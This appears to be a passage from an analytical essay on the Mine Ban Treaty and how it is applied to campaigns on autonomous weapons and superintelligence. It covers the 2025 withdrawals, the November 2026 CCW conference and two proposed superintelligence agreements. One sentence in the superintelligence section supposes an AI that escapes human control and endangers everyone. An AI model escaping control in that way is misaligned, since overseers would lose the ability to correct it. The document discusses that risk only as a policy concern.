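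Peacetime behaviour cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict that states will stop making mines. Neither explains wartime behaviour very well. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since February 2022, causing hundreds of casualties and contaminating vast areas. One type, the POM-3, is delivered by rocket and has a sensor that responds to footsteps. Its designers claimed in 2015 that it could tell soldiers from civilians. Markings show that Russia made some of these mines as recently as 2021. After decades of abstaining, Russia cast the only vote against the UN resolution in 2024. Myanmar's army has laid mines in every year that the Monitor has reported on.

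Mines still have some military value, since an army that saw no use for them would not have designed the POM-3. There is no sign that the treaty has stopped any non-member that wanted mines for a war it was fighting, but it has probably influenced governments that were undecided and had no urgent use for them.

### Five states leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, which no state had left before. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed on 1 April. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat, but that leaving would give it more ways to prepare for changes.

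| State | Gave notice | Left the treaty | Stated plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire mines |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire mines |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire and produce mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Produce mines |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Produce mines |

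All five had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine and voted for the annual UN resolution. In October 2024 Finland and its Nordic neighbours urged every state to join the treaty without delay, and less than six months later Finland announced that it would leave.

The ICBL answers the military case largely by citing the armies' own earlier statements. Latvia's forces had advised against leaving the treaty in January 2024. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to leave, three months before the ministers recommended doing so. The Finnish Defence Forces had written in 2022 that they did not see anti-personnel mines as a critical and necessary capability. The ICBL also repeats its original argument that mines harm civilians during a war and long after it.

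The armies' statements are awkward for the ministers, and Finland has not published the review behind its decision. But the statements do not settle whether mines are worth having, because Merilo was talking about current needs, and a small country that expects an invasion may still benefit from a weapon that is not necessary. The ICBL's argument about harm to civilians is stronger. These governments would be laying mines to defend their own territory, so most of the civilians at risk afterwards would be their own citizens.

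Some of the plans have since become more concrete. Finland intends to acquire one million mines, as Overton reported in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026). Counter-IED Report, a trade digest, reported in February 2026 that Poland was preparing to mine its eastern borders. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch wrote that new use, production and acquisition of mines had contributed to the 2025 casualties. The five departing states can hardly have added to those casualties, because the treaty still bound them until the last days of 2025.

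### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave in the same way. Instead, it told the UN on 18 July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The explanatory note to its suspension law relies on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 62 of that convention lets a state leave or suspend some treaties after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine argues that it joined the mine ban relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It says Russia's invasion removed the basis for its consent to the ban.

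The ICBL, drawing on an analysis by Human Rights Watch, calls Ukraine's suspension of the treaty unlawful. The treaty applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and forbids withdrawal during a war. A suspension that lasts until the war ends would give Ukraine everything a wartime withdrawal would have. The invasion also does not count as an unforeseen change, because the negotiators expected wars and wrote the treaty to apply in them.

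This is a strong argument. The ICBL also makes a weaker one, that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's plea during armed conflict. The article provides only that the Vienna Convention does not prejudge how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty, which leaves the question open.

The other members are right about the law, but that has not given them a way to enforce it. At least 22 of them expressed concern about the five withdrawals, but the ICBL describes the public reaction to the withdrawals and the suspension as relatively muted. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urged governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning both.

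### A neighbour outside the ban

A member of the treaty stays bound even when a non-member's army is mining its land. Most members give up little by accepting this, because no such army threatens them. The five states that have left all border Russia, as does Ukraine. Norway, a NATO member, also borders Russia, but it has stayed in the treaty and criticised the withdrawals, so a dangerous neighbour does not by itself force a government to leave.

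The rule against leaving in wartime may have led the five states to leave sooner. A government that fears an invasion can see from Ukraine's position that it won't be able to leave if it waits until war begins. This may help explain why Finland decided to leave while it faced no immediate threat.

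## What did campaigns against killer robots and superintelligence take from the model?

Campaigners reused the landmine model twice before applying it to AI. At the end of a CCW review conference in 2006, only 25 states backed a Swedish declaration on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway invited governments to negotiate in Oslo anyway. As in the landmine talks, a two-thirds vote could settle matters if consensus failed, and governments adopted a ban in 2008. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons drew renewed attention to evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people and worked with states that had none of these weapons. Those states adopted a ban in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

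### What Stop Killer Robots inherited

Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, launched in 2013 with some of the same people as the ICBL. Jody Williams helped to found it, and its first coordinator, Mary Wareham, had earlier run Landmine Monitor. Human Rights Watch again provided much of the early support. The campaign also adopted the ICBL's form, a coalition of independent organisations, and by May 2020 it had 160 members in 66 countries.

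The campaign against killer robots also inherited a strategy. According to Rosert and Sauer, its main argument was that machines would be unable to tell civilians from combatants, the same legal objection that had worked against mines and cluster munitions. The campaign wanted a treaty prohibiting the weapons and would seek one first in the CCW, then elsewhere if the consensus rule made that impossible.

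Deminers and surgeons started the landmine campaign because of the injuries they were seeing, whereas opposition to autonomous weapons started among academics. Some of them formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 to warn about weapons that hardly any army had yet used. The campaign against these weapons therefore relied more on expert warnings and imagined scenarios than on hospital records. Tens of thousands of engineers, researchers and public figures signed open letters, and a widely watched film, *Slaughterbots*, showed what swarms of small autonomous drones might do.

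### Why autonomous weapons are a harder target

Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that it was copying past successes too closely. They share its aim of a binding treaty, and Sauer belongs to the academic committee that helped start it. Their account of the three weapons, as things stood in 2020, comes to this:

| | Anti-personnel mines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
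| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible victims | Amputees, photographs and hospital data | Few, but people can easily imagine going blind | No data showing a crisis, and no characteristic injury |
| Definable category | Fairly easy to recognise | Fairly easy to recognise | A function that almost any weapon could have |
| Military value | Taken for granted until studies disputed it | Can disable sensors as well as blind crews | Faster attacks, fewer personnel, no radio link to lose |
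| Clear illegality | Cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers | Cause unnecessary suffering | Not illegal in every use |

The CCW banned blinding lasers before armies had used them much, which seems an encouraging precedent for autonomous weapons. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal issues, and it won governments over with little public campaigning. But the ban covered only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep those that measure distances, guide munitions or disable equipment. A comparable rule for autonomous weapons would require governments to give up more, since the military advantage comes largely from letting the machine select and attack targets without waiting for a person.

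Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than landmines. A mine is an object that an inspector can hold, but autonomy can vary from one task to the next in the same weapon, and an autonomous drone may look exactly like one with a remote pilot. The usual legal argument against autonomous weapons, that they can't spare civilians as well as human operators do, is also insecure. Even some opponents accept that armies could use them lawfully in limited circumstances, and better sensors and software might make them as good as human operators at sparing civilians, or better. A campaign built on the legal argument would then lose its main case, a risk the landmine campaign did not face to the same degree.

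One row of the comparison is out of date. Rosert and Sauer wrote that gruesome images of victims did not yet exist, but Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, mentions reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Campaigners can now point to victims, but unlike the surgeons who treated landmine victims, they cannot prove the cause from the wounds. Shrapnel makes the same wound whether a person or a program chose the target, so they need evidence from the weapon or from the people who launched it.

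### Three recommendations

Rosert and Sauer proposed three changes. The first was to argue mainly from human dignity, on the grounds that letting a machine decide whether someone lives or dies treats that person as an object. More accurate machines would not answer this objection, and they expected the public to feel it more strongly. The second was to require human control over the use of force, which avoids having to define a class of forbidden weapons. The third was to stay in the CCW and press it to decide by majority vote, since the convention does not require consensus.

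The campaign has moved closest to the second. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (November 2026) sums up the campaign's policy as a call for new law "to ensure human control over force". This shift cannot be credited entirely to Rosert and Sauer, because the campaign had begun to include such a duty in its treaty proposals in 2019. The campaign still wants states to ban some autonomous weapons, while regulating others, and its petition still asks for a treaty "banning killer robots".

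The campaign now also makes an argument about dignity. It opposes "digital dehumanisation", its term for technology that reduces the value of people, but its public statements still stress its older argument, the danger to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) also stressed this danger, warning that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". This emphasis seems sensible now that there are reports of civilian deaths. Dignity is the more durable objection, but a government that fears invasion may not give up a useful weapon to protect dignity, especially if it would otherwise kill the same soldiers with artillery.

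The third recommendation has made no progress. States that benefit from a veto have good reason to defend it, and in November 2026 Russia used procedural objections to stop the CCW from holding some of its formal meetings.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's member states first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a group of government experts that began meeting in 2017. For years the group's job was to discuss the subject and report back. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee at the coming review conference, suggested a slower timetable with a draft by 2028.

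On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW to start negotiating "an instrument", which need not be legally binding. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, the five states that voted against were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Fewer states supported a legally binding instrument. Midway through the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of one.

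The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates met informally instead. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" without insisting on a binding protocol.

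Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposed text changed over the final two days. Early in the week, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight it became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

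At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by 3.30. The 128 members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, with a report due in 2028, but have not decided whether the instrument will be binding.

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots urged states to reject any mandate that left the outcome open, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". Treaty supporters accepted such a mandate anyway. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

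### Should supporters leave the CCW?

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early for an Ottawa-style process on killer robots. Only 30 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons supported a ban. Most were from the global South, and Austria was the only EU country among them. Norway and Canada, which had led on earlier bans, were fairly quiet. Drawing on research into how international norms spread, Rosert and Sauer suggested that success would need the support of about a third of all states, including some influential ones, and one government willing to lead.

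Lack of state support is no longer the obstacle to binding rules on autonomous weapons, and a minimum number of supporters may never have been strictly required. The rules now have 98 supporters, well over the 65 that make up a third of the UN's 193 members. Canada announced the Ottawa Process when about 50 states publicly supported a ban on landmines, and Norway had the support of only 25 on cluster munitions. If all 98 are CCW members, they exceed the 86 votes needed for a two-thirds majority of its 128 members.

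They also have experienced diplomats. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Mexico, four of the seven states behind the October proposal, belonged to the core group that prepared the Mine Ban Treaty. But no government has yet taken Canada's role. Campaigners have suggested a process outside the CCW, as have "some observers and former military officials", according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). A foreign minister who offered to host the talks and set a date would change the situation much more than another statement from either group.

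The 2026 mandate also gives cautious governments a reason to wait until 2028. Supporters of a mine ban had no such reason once the CCW finished its work on mines in May 1996. Several countries that joined the mine ban, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, are now resisting binding rules or looking for a compromise, so a breakaway treaty might begin without much of the Western support that the mine ban had.

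The case for staying in the Geneva talks is that the military powers take part in them. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the next stage should work out which weapons international law can forbid and which it can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that tired negotiators said the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament could still function. If the United States and Russia accepted even modest binding rules, those rules would cover weapons that a treaty among willing states would not.

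The case for leaving the CCW is that it has not produced a new protocol since 2003, and armies are already using the technology. After the conference, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI, urged frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard" (Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026)). One possibility is the UN General Assembly, where states can vote. It set up the negotiations for the nuclear ban.

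The argument for leaving is better on procedure, because staying would help only if the United States and Russia changed their minds, and they spent the autumn opposing even a promise to negotiate. It is weaker on results, because a treaty without them would not restrain their weapons, and its members, unlike those of the landmine treaty, would have no minefields to clear in the meantime. They would still gain a common standard for their own armies and exports, which matters for a technology that many smaller states can buy.

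In the spring of 1996, governments that wanted a mine ban met campaigners in Geneva while the official talks continued. In 2026, a similar group could start drafting a treaty on autonomous weapons while still attending the CCW sessions. It would have a text ready by 2028, which would give the United States and Russia some reason to bargain.

### Superintelligence: borrowing or resemblance?

The campaign against superintelligence is linked to the landmine campaign much less directly, through organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, which had worked beside veterans of the landmine campaign. The institute never formally joined Stop Killer Robots, but it shared that campaign's aims and was the driving force behind the film *Slaughterbots*. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad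 scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

That documented connection between campaigns shows how the landmine model could have reached this one, but not that anyone copied it. A short demand that people of very different politics can sign resembles the ICBL's joint call of 1992, but many campaigns have used such demands. In his statement on autonomous weapons, Tegmark argues that disarmament has succeeded in tense times before, but he does not name the mine ban. The two most relevant treaty designs also need to be judged on their own merits, because resembling the Ottawa Process would not make either of them work.

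*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that middle powers start without the superpowers, as the Ottawa states did. They would agree not to build superintelligence and would check on one another. They would then use trade restrictions and, as the coalition grew, heavier pressure to deter all other countries, including the United States and China, from building it.

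The middle powers would have to stop the holdouts from building superintelligence, because one that escaped human control would endanger members and non-members alike. This is a large departure from the landmine model. The Ottawa states hoped that a ban would shame Russia and China into restraint, but their treaty did not depend on it.

If a leading developer stays out of a treaty, the benefit depends on how much the members can withhold from it. The Netherlands, for example, has the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. A coalition that included such suppliers could slow a holdout, and the time gained might be valuable even if the holdout never joined. But a superpower could retaliate, and it would keep the chips it already had. If the pressure failed, members would have given up their own projects and would still face the danger.

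By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, envisages a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft agreement would ban training an AI system with more than 10^24 computing operations and require monitoring of training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners of chip clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, would have to put the clusters where inspectors could monitor their use.

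A computing threshold avoids part of the problem that Rosert and Sauer found with autonomous weapons, because officials can count operations and chips more easily than they can define autonomy. But the threshold becomes less meaningful as better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, so the draft would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would find this research much harder to check than chips.

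The draft needs far more intrusive verification than the Mine Ban Treaty, and includes it. Doctors and journalists can discover that an army has laid mines, and governments can then respond, but the draft's supporters fear that the first violation involving superintelligence could be irreversible.

If a smaller country refused to join, the United States and China could together pressure it and deny it chips, so the agreement could still mostly work. If either of them refused, the other would probably not limit its own research for long while its main rival continued. The remaining members could still track chips and prepare inspections for a later agreement, but they could not prevent the absent superpower from building superintelligence.
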